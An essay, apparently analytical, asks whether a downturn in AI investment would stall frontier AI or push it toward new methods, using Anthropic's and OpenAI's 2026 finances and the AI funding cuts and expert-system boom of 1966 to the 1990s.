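# Would an AI investment downturn stall frontier AI or turn it toward new methods?

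## How frontier AI is paid for, and what a downturn could change

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train frontier AI models, which are those at or near the highest capability of the day. These frontier laboratories all rely on one family of methods, in which very large neural networks learn from huge amounts of data on huge numbers of chips. The chips and the data centres that house them now cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, more than the laboratories' own profits can cover, so the work depends on others being willing to pay in advance.

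An AI investment downturn would be a sustained fall in the money available to AI developers. A fall in share prices may or may not lead to one. If funding did shrink, research could go one of three ways. In a stall, progress slows markedly and no other method takes over. In a redirection, money and researchers move to a different method, which then advances. In a consolidation, fewer and richer organisations continue with the same method. A stall would give governments and safety researchers time, whereas a redirection could leave them with tests and rules designed for a different kind of system. Consolidation would give a handful of firms control of the most capable models.

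A method that loses its dominance may disappear or become part of what replaces it. Google Translate for years relied on statistics about which phrases in one language match which phrases in another. From 2016 Google moved the service to neural networks, which made the phrase statistics redundant. In game-playing programs, however, the older method of search remained in use. Chess programs had always searched through possible sequences of moves, and AlphaGo, the program with which Google's DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, still did, but it added neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. Large language models could likewise lose their dominance but remain in use as a component of later systems, or as a tool for building them.

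### Why the dominant method keeps costing more

Today's dominant method starts from the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across a large part of what people have written, and the training software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to reduce its errors. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the numbers again to make successful behaviour more likely. The company then runs the model for its users, which is called inference. All of these stages require compute, meaning both the computing work and the chips that do it.

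Costs rise at every stage. Models improve fairly predictably as they get larger and train on more data, but each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute. Before a large training run, researchers test their ideas in many smaller ones, and the large run may still fail. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes Anthropic's admission that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed". Inference costs rise as more people use the models, and as newer models write out long reasoning before they answer or work on a task for hours.

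AI laboratories normally keep secret how they divide their compute. The best figures are for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. It published its S-1, the prospectus that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the filing to break down the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers accounted for $2.38 billion, or at most 27%, and free access to Claude for up to another $640 million. At least $5.93 billion, about 66%, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, paying customers' share had been as high as 44%.

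These are estimates, because Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and does not publish the split. The research category also includes some inference, such as when an Anthropic engineer has Claude write code. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so the customers' share might well have been larger with more chips. Even so, it seems safe to say that most of the compute went into making the next model rather than serving the current one to customers.

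Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026 from the same period a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That implies spending of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, more than in the first half.

### Where the money comes from

Customers are the most obvious source of money. Many of Anthropic's business customers pay by the amount of text the model processes, so they can cut their spending overnight. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts this weakness with the company's fixed payments for compute. OpenAI has about 100 million paying ChatGPT users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and they can leave too. Revenue could therefore drop within a quarter, but only if customers decided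 the product was not worth the price or ran short of money. A loss of investor confidence would not directly cause such a drop, but it could do so indirectly, since some customers are start-ups that pay their AI bills with venture capital.

The operating cash of the large technology companies is much steadier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn it from older businesses such as retail, advertising and software, and use it for capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Some of their money goes directly to the laboratories. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and that Google has committed up to $40 billion. Advertising income does not depend on sentiment about AI, and a half-built data centre is expensive to abandon, so these companies would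 probably cut spending over several quarters of revised budgets. Google also has its own frontier laboratory to supply. This steadier funding is probably the best reason to expect consolidation rather than a stall.

Selling shares can bring in large sums quickly, but this funding can also stop quickly. Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May 2026, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put the expected proceeds of its initial public offering (IPO) at another $100 billion. Several of the buyers in the May round had a commercial interest in AI's growth. According to the announcement published by the Singaporean state investor GIC, $15 billion came from large cloud companies, and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also took part. A bad week in the markets can postpone an offering, but it does not affect money a company has already raised, and Anthropic has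 spent little of its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand.

AI companies also rely on debt, through bonds and private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks). The research institute Epoch AI traced this borrowing step by step in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026), starting with Anthropic's announcement of $50 billion of computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, borrowed by other companies.

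In the larger part of the financing, Anthropic promises to lease more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, for five years. AI XPV Platform, a company created only for this transaction, borrows up to $34.5 billion from funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, from Blackstone and from several banks. It buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent pays the interest and repays the loans. If the rent stops, the lenders have a claim on the racks. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with about $24 billion due by summer 2027. Five data centre projects, with a combined 1.43 gigawatts for computing equipment, borrowed a further $15.2 billion under a similar arrangement. Fluidstack rents the space from them and supplies it to Anthropic.

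Lenders can refuse new deals within weeks, but loans already committed are harder to withdraw. A credit freeze would therefore presumably first affect chip deliveries due a year or more later.

Much of this lending depends on supplier financing, the investment or credit that a chip maker or cloud company gives its own customers. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, has promised to cover lenders' losses on $30 billion of the chip debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The largest protected portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5%. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost an extra $660 million a year, which a company with Anthropic's revenue could afford. The guarantee probably affects the amount lenders will supply more than the rate they charge. Google gives the data centre lenders similar protection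 in case Fluidstack stops paying rent.

Such guarantees seem least dependable when a laboratory would most need new ones. Broadcom would have to pay out after a customer had failed, when second-hand racks might be selling for little and its own orders falling. It cannot withdraw the guarantees it has already made, but it could stop making new ones within a quarter or two.

The financing of frontier AI depends on long contracts for computing capacity, which provide no money themselves but let other companies borrow against them. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by June 30 had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. These contracts run out more slowly than the other sources of support, since the main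 ones last about three to ten years and few allow an early exit. A laboratory therefore keeps its chips through a bad year but has to keep paying for them.

Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. That seems right for the months it studied. Lenders showed striking confidence, committing much of the money before Anthropic's revenue rose from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. But because revenue did rise, those lenders have not yet had to respond to a disappointment. Epoch AI's case for still larger deals also assumes that the laboratories and their market keep growing, an assumption that would no longer hold in a downturn.

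### The accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

By mid-2026, customers were roughly paying for all of Anthropic's current compute, including research. In the first half of the year, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $693 million, but its operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash. The far larger net losses in the headlines, $80.7 billion for the first half, came mostly from an accounting rule that records a loss when notes convertible into Anthropic's shares gain value, as they did when its valuation rose. In the third quarter, revenue was $16.96 billion and the operating loss $567 million, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, which cites the amended prospectus. That loss includes a $2 billion charge for a donation-matching programme, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic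 reports $567 million loss* describes as non-cash.

They were not yet paying for the growth that Anthropic has committed to. At the end of September its commitments stood at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, and a total of $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. After the first year, payments average $116 billion a year, while revenue at the third quarter's pace is about $68 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by about 70% to cover those payments, before salaries and other expenses. That increase is modest by Anthropic's own record, since its revenue rose 47% in the third quarter alone, but growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before.

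How far Anthropic could shrink these bills depends on the exit terms. Tom's Hardware collected them from the October version of the prospectus:

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion | five-year leases | No, except on default |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
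| Google | at least $114.5 billion | to July 2033 | No, except on Google's uncured breach |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | to April 2036 | No, except on Amazon's uncured breach |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | to May 2033 | No, except on Microsoft's uncured breach or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
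| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site or misses delivery dates |

The SpaceXAI contract, which costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, is the only large item that Anthropic could drop at will. The amended filing raised the Google minimum to $121.3 billion. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. If a supplier fails to build the capacity, Anthropic pays nothing for it but also doesn't get the chips.

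OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its third-quarter revenue grew by roughly half to $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss widened from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) notes that the adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. An operating loss is also not the same as cash spent. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that the two companies' revenue figures are not exactly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

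None of this closes the gap. OpenAI raised $11 billion in November, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. The $11 billion is about one quarter's adjusted loss. Unless OpenAI has reserves to cover many such quarters, a year without willing investors would force it to cut back or find a richer owner. Anthropic could get through the same year on its cash.

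### From share prices to compute

When investors trade a company's existing shares, they pay each other rather than the company, so a fall in the share price doesn't reduce the company's cash. In autumn 2026, some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, but its $132 billion in cash and its contracts did not change. A company can maintain its spending through a market fall like that for as long as its cash, revenue and signed contracts last.

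A downturn would first make it harder for AI companies to raise money by selling new shares. To raise $100 billion, a company gives up 5% ownership at a valuation of $2 trillion and a little under 7% at $1.5 trillion. The difference is unpleasant but bearable, so a lower valuation matters less than a lack of buyers. Less visibly, employees who no longer trust the value of their shares will want more of their pay in cash. OpenAI's pay in shares came to $2.6 billion in one quarter.

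A high valuation reassures lenders that shareholders would put in more money before letting a laboratory default. Once the valuation falls, lenders would probably ask for higher interest or a larger guarantee, or decline to lend. This would first hurt the neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips usually bought with borrowed money. Anthropic's amended prospectus lists the risk that partners may fail to secure the funding to buy chips for capacity Anthropic has already contracted.

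A data centre that goes unfunded reduces the supply of compute only after a delay. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a credit freeze would affect its research about that much later. It could fill part of the gap on the short-term market, where it bought $5 billion of capacity in the third quarter at a much higher price than under its long contracts. In a downturn, short-term capacity might become cheap as weaker companies gave up their chips, but only companies that still had cash could buy it.

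Cutting research would save a laboratory little at first if it must pay for its chips whether or not it uses them. It could instead move chips from research to serving paying customers, provided that customers still wanted more than it could serve. Research compute would then shrink while total spending stayed level, so an outsider who watched only capital expenditure would miss the cut in research.

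## The cuts of 1966 to 1976: machine translation, speech recognition and robotics

Between 1966 and 1976, governments withdrew money from machine translation, speech recognition and general research on reasoning and robots. Most of the programs followed rules that people had written by hand. Twenty years later, statistical methods dominated speech recognition and were gaining ground in translation, while much of the rest of AI had turned to programs full of specialist knowledge. It looks as if the cuts turned research toward new methods. To judge whether they did, we need to know when those methods began and who paid for them.

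### Machine translation after ALPAC

From the mid-1950s, the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA paid for research on translating Russian documents by computer. In April 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge the results. Its chairman was John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm. Two other members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it.

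Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, reread the committee's report of November 1966 and found an argument about cost, which is narrower than the claim the report is known for, that machine translation is impossible. The committee decided at the outset that intellectual interest did not justify supporting the research, which would have to save money, improve performance or meet an operational need.

The committee then found no need for machine translation. Government agencies had no vacant posts for translators, and one translation service had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 a month. The Air Force's computer system took 109 days to deliver a document, mainly because people had to correct and prepare the output, while outside contractors took at least 65 days. Uncorrected output was quicker to produce, but people needed about twice as long to read it. The committee calculated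 that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor and did not justify the money. He criticises the committee for comparing general-purpose systems, two of them still prototypes, with a 1954 demonstration that could handle only a small set of chosen sentences. The committee also considered only the US government's need for Russian translation and ignored what businesses might want translated from other languages.

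ALPAC put the government's spending over ten years at $20 million. Hutchins thinks American translation research received closer to $12–13 million, because ALPAC's total included foreign projects, conferences and probably a good deal of computer equipment. Nearly all of this support ended. He estimates that the field was neglected in the United States for about ten years, and that government money was scarce for about twenty. But the government had begun withdrawing support before the report. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and the Georgetown University group, whose system ALPAC singled out for criticism, had received no funding since 1963.

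The committee proposed a shift toward dictionaries and other aids for human translators. Pierce separately urged the National Science Foundation to provide large-scale funding for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. Neither proposal was the source of the method that eventually became dominant.

The researchers who stayed in the field mostly kept their method. Wayne State University continued its work until 1972. The University of Texas continued until 1975 and restarted its project in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. Georgetown's system remained in use at a US nuclear laboratory and a European one in Italy. Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962, developed a forerunner of Systran, which became a well-known commercial system.

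Work also continued in Europe and Japan. Hutchins recounts in *Machine Translation* that when the field revived in the 1980s, the new approaches were mostly "transfer" systems. These analyse a sentence's grammar, convert the structure into that of the other language and then produce the words. They were more elaborate than the early programs, but people still wrote the rules. So for about twenty years, the cut reduced the number of American projects but did not lead to a new dominant method.

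### Pierce's letter and the DARPA speech programme

In 1969 Pierce published a letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in the journal of the Acoustical Society of America. As the Japanese speech researcher 古井 (2015) summarises it in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, Pierce argued that people hear surprisingly little of what others say and fill in the rest from what they know. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent non-native speaker cannot. A general speech recogniser would therefore need something like a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, which no computer had. Pierce also accused the field of wasting money on experiments that produced no reliable knowledge. Bell Laboratories stopped its own speech recognition work and resumed it some years later with Itakura, a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

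DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, took the opposite view. Lawrence Roberts, who ran its computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee that Pierce chaired. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Roberts wanted a system that could recognise 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. The targets limited errors of meaning to fewer than 10% of cases. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund a second five-year project.

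Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the targets. The thesis *The Harpy speech recognition system* explains that its design came from comparing two earlier programs at the university. Hearsay-1 stored its knowledge of speech as procedures, whereas Dragon used a network of possible states with a probability for each step between them. Harpy kept the network but dropped those probabilities, and it saved time by following only the few most promising paths. In 1976 it could find documents in response to spoken requests. Reddy (1980) reported in *Words into action II* that it recognised 98% of words correctly on a low-cost minicomputer, as long as speakers kept to the vocabulary and sentences of one task.

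DARPA still refused the second project. According to the National Research Council, nobody had settled the details of testing at the start, so researchers could not agree on whether Harpy had passed. Some DARPA managers thought the programme had failed. J.C.R. Licklider, one of its advisers, believed it had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". If he was right, the programme lost its funding despite doing roughly what its contract required.

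### How hidden Markov models replaced rules

The DARPA programme already included the method that later became dominant in speech recognition, the hidden Markov model. James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, had built Dragon around this statistical technique, which mathematicians had developed outside AI.

With hand-written rules, an expert has to put into words how people speak. One rule might be that English speakers often drop the "t" in "last week". Another might list the words that can follow "where is". If two rules conflict, or a speaker does something no rule covers, somebody has to write another.

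People still have to design a hidden Markov model, but its probabilities are estimated from recordings. The designer represents each word as a chain of states, roughly one for each sound. At any moment the speaker is in one of these states, which are called "hidden" because the computer cannot observe them directly. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. Each state also has a probability of producing each kind of sound. To represent these sounds, IBM's early system turned every hundredth of a second of speech into one of 200 symbols.

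The computer trains the model by adjusting its probabilities until the model fits recordings of known sentences well. If many speakers drop the "t" in "last week", the probabilities can reflect this without a special rule.

To recognise a new recording, the program looks for the string of words W that makes the following product largest, where A is the sound signal:

P(A | W) × P(W)

P(A | W) is the probability that those words would produce those sounds, and P(W) is the probability that somebody would say those words. Suppose the sounds fit "chips" slightly better than "ships", with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02. If the previous words make "ships" ten times as likely as "chips", say 0.01 against 0.001, the products are 0.0002 for "ships" and 0.00003 for "chips", so the program chooses "ships".

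This partly answers Pierce. He was right that listeners rely on expectations, but a computer could get useful expectations by counting words, without anything like a native speaker's intelligence. IBM estimated P(W) from how often sequences of three words occurred in a large body of text. Many perfectly good sequences never occurred there, and a probability of zero would have prevented the program from ever recognising them. IBM therefore mixed the frequencies f of three-word sequences, two-word sequences and single words:

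P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

The weights λ add up to one. Even if the full sequence is new, the program can fall back on the pair or the single word.

### IBM's speech group and DARPA's return

IBM began its speech research before DARPA's programme ended. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that the company feared computers would become fast enough for every customer's needs, leaving nobody to buy better ones. Speech recognition was likely to need a lot of computing. A task force recommended a research group in 1971, and the group started in early 1972. Frederick Jelinek, who took charge of it that summer, came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. He treated speech as a message that the sound signal had distorted.

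The Bakers moved to IBM in the mid-1970s. Their program there could handle 1,000 words of continuous speech but took about an hour to decode one sentence. They left in 1979 for Verbex, a speech company owned by Exxon, which quit the speech business less than three years later. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems, which survived its early years on custom projects, government research contracts and simpler products.

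Jelinek's group kept its funding. Around 1978 it switched from artificial test sentences to text from IBM's internal correspondence, with a 5,000-word vocabulary. By 1984 its Tangora system worked in nearly real time, but users had to pause between words and train the system to their own voices.

DARPA resumed large-scale speech funding in the same year. After the dispute over Harpy, DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. Every year the teams tested their systems on the same material, and the National Bureau of Standards helped run the evaluations. According to the National Research Council, the participants quickly copied whatever worked best, which may have narrowed the range of approaches. In *Fred Jelinek*, the linguist Liberman (2010) considers Jelinek's part in establishing such competitions more important than his technical contributions.

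Jelinek also visited DARPA in 1987 to ask for a large public collection of language samples. His request led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, and researchers could then train statistical models without IBM's resources.

### Statistical translation at IBM

IBM's speech group started work on translation in 1987, with almost the same formula. To translate a French sentence F, the program chose the English sentence E with the largest P(F | E) × P(E), treating the French as a distorted version of an English original. The P(E) term favoured natural English, and P(F | E) favoured English that matched the French. To estimate P(F | E), the group needed many sentences in both languages, which it found in the Hansards, the proceedings of the Canadian parliament.

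Experts were hostile to the statistical approach. In 1988 the group submitted its first results to Coling, a leading computational linguistics conference, and an anonymous reviewer wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science". The reviewer noted that the mathematician Warren Weaver had recognised the possibility of a statistical approach by 1949, and claimed that everyone had known it to be mistaken by 1950. Ney (2012) links this attitude to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1969 dismissed the probability of a sentence as a useless notion. Most experts on language processing and AI agreed with Chomsky. Twenty-two years after ALPAC, the loss of government money had not made specialists noticeably more willing to try statistics.

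The group published its approach in 1990, and DARPA supported the work in the early 1990s. According to Ney (2007), the results were comparable to Systran's. Two leading members, Robert Mercer and Peter Brown, left IBM for a hedge fund in 1993, and publicly funded projects then carried out much of the research. The shift to statistical translation was still slow. Germany's Verbmobil project on speech translation employed about 100 scientists a year between 1993 and 2000, but only about five worked on the statistical approach, and only from 1996. DARPA ran a larger programme on translating Arabic and Chinese news from 2001 to 2004.

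### The Lighthill report and DARPA's turn to applications

The British cut was broader. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded British university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI, partly because of a quarrel within Edinburgh's AI department, one of the largest in the country.

Lighthill's report, published in 1973, divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that consisted largely of building robots. He approved of some work of the first two kinds but thought the bridge had failed. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten choices at each step, it faces 100 possible sequences after two steps and 10 billion after ten. General methods that solved toy problems would therefore fail on real ones. He observed that programs did better where their designers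 had supplied detailed knowledge of one narrow subject.

The British government used the report to justify ending support for AI at most universities. Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex were among the few that continued. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a £350 million response to Japan's plans for advanced computers.

In the United States, the pressure for practical results began before Lighthill's report. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. Roberts also gave AI its own line in DARPA's budget, which led to closer scrutiny. After the report, a panel called the American Study Group raised similar doubts, and DARPA moved money from robotics to work with specific military goals. This hurt SRI, the California research institute that had built the mobile robot Shakey. Lighthill's influence is disputed,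 and the AI researcher Saul Amarel maintained that the report did not affect the United States.

According to the National Research Council, funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell under Roberts but came with more demands for reports and tangible results. This account is milder than those in popular histories, which often describe American AI money as drying up in the mid-1970s. The historian Thomas Haigh found that membership of SIGART, the main American association for AI researchers, grew from 1,241 when Lighthill's report appeared to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership doesn't measure research money, but this growth suggests that the field had not collapsed.

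Many researchers were moving toward knowledge-based programs, which rely on a large store of facts and rules about one subject. DENDRAL, at Stanford, used chemists' rules to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. MYCIN used doctors' rules to help diagnose blood infections. Its designers kept these rules separate from the part of the program that reasoned with them, so others could reuse that part for different subjects. Such programs reduced the combinatorial explosion because expert knowledge ruled out most possibilities in advance. They became the basis of the expert systems industry of the 1980s.

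This change also started before the cuts. Stanford began DENDRAL in 1965, with money from NASA and later DARPA, and MYCIN in 1972. Knowledge-based programs could solve practical problems, so DARPA's new priorities probably helped them spread, but those priorities did not create the method.

### Did the cuts cause the change of method?

The evidence from speech recognition and translation suggests that the cuts did not cause the change in methods. In speech, the new work began before the funding was cut, and the researchers who lost funding were not the ones who switched. The Bakers developed Dragon inside DARPA's programme, and IBM's group was four years old when DARPA refused the second project. In translation, the new method came twenty years after the cut, from people who had previously worked on speech. The translation researchers who had lived through ALPAC continued with rules or left.

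There is still a reasonable case that the refusal to fund a second speech recognition project helped statistical methods take hold. The money would probably have gone to many of the same teams, most of which used hand-written rules, and five more years of funding might have entrenched their approach. Carnegie Mellon's statistical system, Dragon, was very different from mainstream AI work, and even Harpy, which borrowed from it, dropped Dragon's transition probabilities. But a second project might also have paid for more work on Dragon, so the refusal could equally have delayed the change.

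The case for an indirect effect is stronger. The quarrel over Harpy led DARPA to agree on tests in advance when it resumed funding speech recognition in 1984, which made better-performing methods hard to ignore. The renewed funding, with its new conditions, probably helped statistical speech recognition more than the cut had.

Faster computers explain much of the timing, and continued government funding in 1966 could not have bought a computer as fast as those of 1987. If a sentence lasts about four seconds, the Bakers' program at IBM was roughly 900 times too slow for live use. Dragon Systems did not sell a general-purpose program for continuous speech until 1997, after the Bakers had concluded that desktop computers would soon be fast enough. Early translation researchers had even weaker computers. *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation* (Hutchins, 1995) describes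 them as short of memory and slow to retrieve stored data.

Data were just as important for translation. Weaver's idea was almost forty years old when IBM took it up, but using it required a large amount of text in two languages and a machine that could process it. More money in the 1970s could have paid people to type and align translations, so the lack of data was partly a funding problem. Funders would have had little reason to pay for this, though, when most specialists believed that statistics could not work.

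Finally, some firms kept funding the research. IBM's support was the most important. It expected the research to increase demand for its own products, a motive similar to that of the memory-chip makers that invested in Anthropic in 2026. But company money was generally unreliable. Bell Laboratories stopped its speech research on Pierce's judgement, and Exxon abandoned Verbex. IBM's speech work was also small enough for a large company to fund for years without a product. DARPA's entire speech programme cost $15 million over five years, so a single rich sponsor could sustain an alternative method. That is much harder if the method needs billions of dollars of chips before anyone can tell whether it works.

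### How many years the cuts cost

Each cut could have delayed progress by at most the length of the funding gap, because other people continued the work and some of it had to wait for better computers anyway. The estimates in the last column are therefore rough judgements.

| Field | Gap in public funding | Who continued | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | About 20 years in the United States | European and Japanese groups, and a few companies | 5–10 years for American rule-based systems; 0–5 years for statistical translation |
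| Speech recognition | 8 years at DARPA, 1976–1984 | IBM and other companies | 2–4 years |
| General AI and robotics | About 10 years in Britain; a partial cut in the United States | A few British universities and the main American centres | 5–10 years in Britain; a few years in American robotics; little or none for knowledge-based programs |

For translation, the smaller figure matters more to the history of methods. IBM's translation work needed the techniques it had developed for speech, which were only practical by the early 1980s. With steady public funding and an earlier effort to collect bilingual text, somebody might have started a few years before 1987, though it's hard to see how they could have started in 1970.

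When DARPA stopped funding speech recognition, the field probably lost more in shared tests and data than in ideas. IBM made progress without shared tests and data, but university groups had no common way to compare their systems until DARPA returned. If the agency had fixed its testing rules in 1976 instead of leaving, the statistical method might have spread several years earlier, although usable products would still have needed cheaper computers.

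The robotics estimate is the least certain. SRI's work on planning and computer vision outlasted its loss of funding, which limited the damage, but a robot project depends on a team and a machine that are hard to reassemble. Britain probably lost more than the United States because it had fewer centres and no sponsor as large as IBM to keep the work going.

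## Lisp machines, expert systems and parallel computers, 1980 to 1995

In the early 1980s, the knowledge-based programs that Stanford had developed with public money became a commercial industry. Software companies sold them as expert systems, and hardware companies sold specialized computers to run them. By 1987 the market for the specialized computers was collapsing, and by the mid-1990s most of the surviving software companies had moved on to other products. DARPA cut its AI funding during the same period, but this was not the only pressure on the industry. Ordinary computers were catching up with the specialized ones, and customers were finding expert systems hard to build and expensive to maintain.

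### How an expert system worked

An expert system applies its stored facts and rules to a particular case with a component called the inference engine. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a study of the industry's start-ups, gives an example from MYCIN, Stanford's program for diagnosing infections. In plain words, the rule is:

*If the infection is meningitis, and no organisms were visible in the stained culture, and the infection may be bacterial, and the patient has serious burns, then there is suggestive evidence of the bacterium Pseudomonas aeruginosa.*

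The expert system MYCIN worked backward from the question it had to answer. To find out which bacteria a patient had, it looked for rules whose conclusions named a bacterium, then checked their conditions. It could prompt the doctor for some of these, such as whether the patient had burns. Others, such as whether the infection might be bacterial, were conclusions of further rules, so MYCIN checked those rules first. Other expert systems worked forward from the known facts, applying every rule that fitted them.

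Since medical evidence is rarely conclusive, MYCIN also gave each rule and each fact a degree of certainty, with 1 as the maximum. It multiplied the certainty of the rule by that of the weakest condition. Suppose the rule above has a certainty of 0.5 and its weakest condition 0.8. The evidence for Pseudomonas is then 0.4. If another rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5, MYCIN combines the two:

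0.4 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7

When two MYCIN rules support the same conclusion, the second can remove half of the doubt left by the first. MYCIN's recommendations were about as accurate as a physician's, but the numbers attached to its rules came from experts' judgement, whereas IBM's speech group was estimating its probabilities from recordings. Because MYCIN could not improve by processing more cases, somebody had to question the experts again and rewrite the rules.

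An inference engine could work with any set of rules, so companies sold engines as empty shells that customers were supposed to fill with their own rules. The best-known sellers were IntelliCorp, Teknowledge, Carnegie Group and Inference.

### Why Lisp needed its own computers

The companies wrote most of the early shells in Lisp, the programming language that American AI researchers preferred. Lisp programs can read and change other programs as data, and programmers can revise them one small piece at a time, which makes experiments easy. In many other languages, the programmer declares in advance whether a variable will hold a whole number, a fraction or something else. Lisp instead tags each piece of data with its type and checks the tag while the program runs. On an ordinary computer of the 1970s, these checks could make a simple addition take five times as long. Lisp programs also needed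 more memory than many computers could handle.

At MIT's AI laboratory, which DARPA funded almost entirely, Tom Knight and Richard Greenblatt had a prototype of a computer for Lisp by 1974. It added numbers and checked their type tags at the same time, and discarded the result if the tags were wrong. Each machine served a single user, while the laboratory's other computers divided their time among many. The design also helped with garbage collection, which frees memory that a program no longer needs.

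By 1980 other laboratories were asking MIT for its Lisp machines. Two groups left MIT to sell them. Greenblatt's group formed Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), and a larger group, which included Knight, formed Symbolics.

### The size of the boom

LMI sold about a dozen Lisp machines in its first year, at $100,000 each. By 1988 all the makers together had sold perhaps 7,000. According to Phillips, the whole market was worth $85 million in 1985 and $200 million in 1986. The sales figures below are calculated from each company's share of the 1986 total.

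| Maker | Share in 1986 | Implied sales | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | 58% | $116 million | Filed for bankruptcy in January 1993 |
| LMI | 13% | $26 million | Filed for bankruptcy in April 1987 |
| Texas Instruments | 12% | $24 million | Ended its Lisp machine line in early 1991 |
| Xerox | 9% | $18 million | Moved the business into a new company in 1988 and closed it in 1989 |

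Expert system software brought in $74 million in 1985, and forecasters expected $800 million by 1990. For AI as a whole, forecasts for 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, but Phillips puts actual revenue at around $400 million. According to some histories, companies were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI by 1985. Most of this went to their own AI departments, so it does not contradict the lower sales figures.

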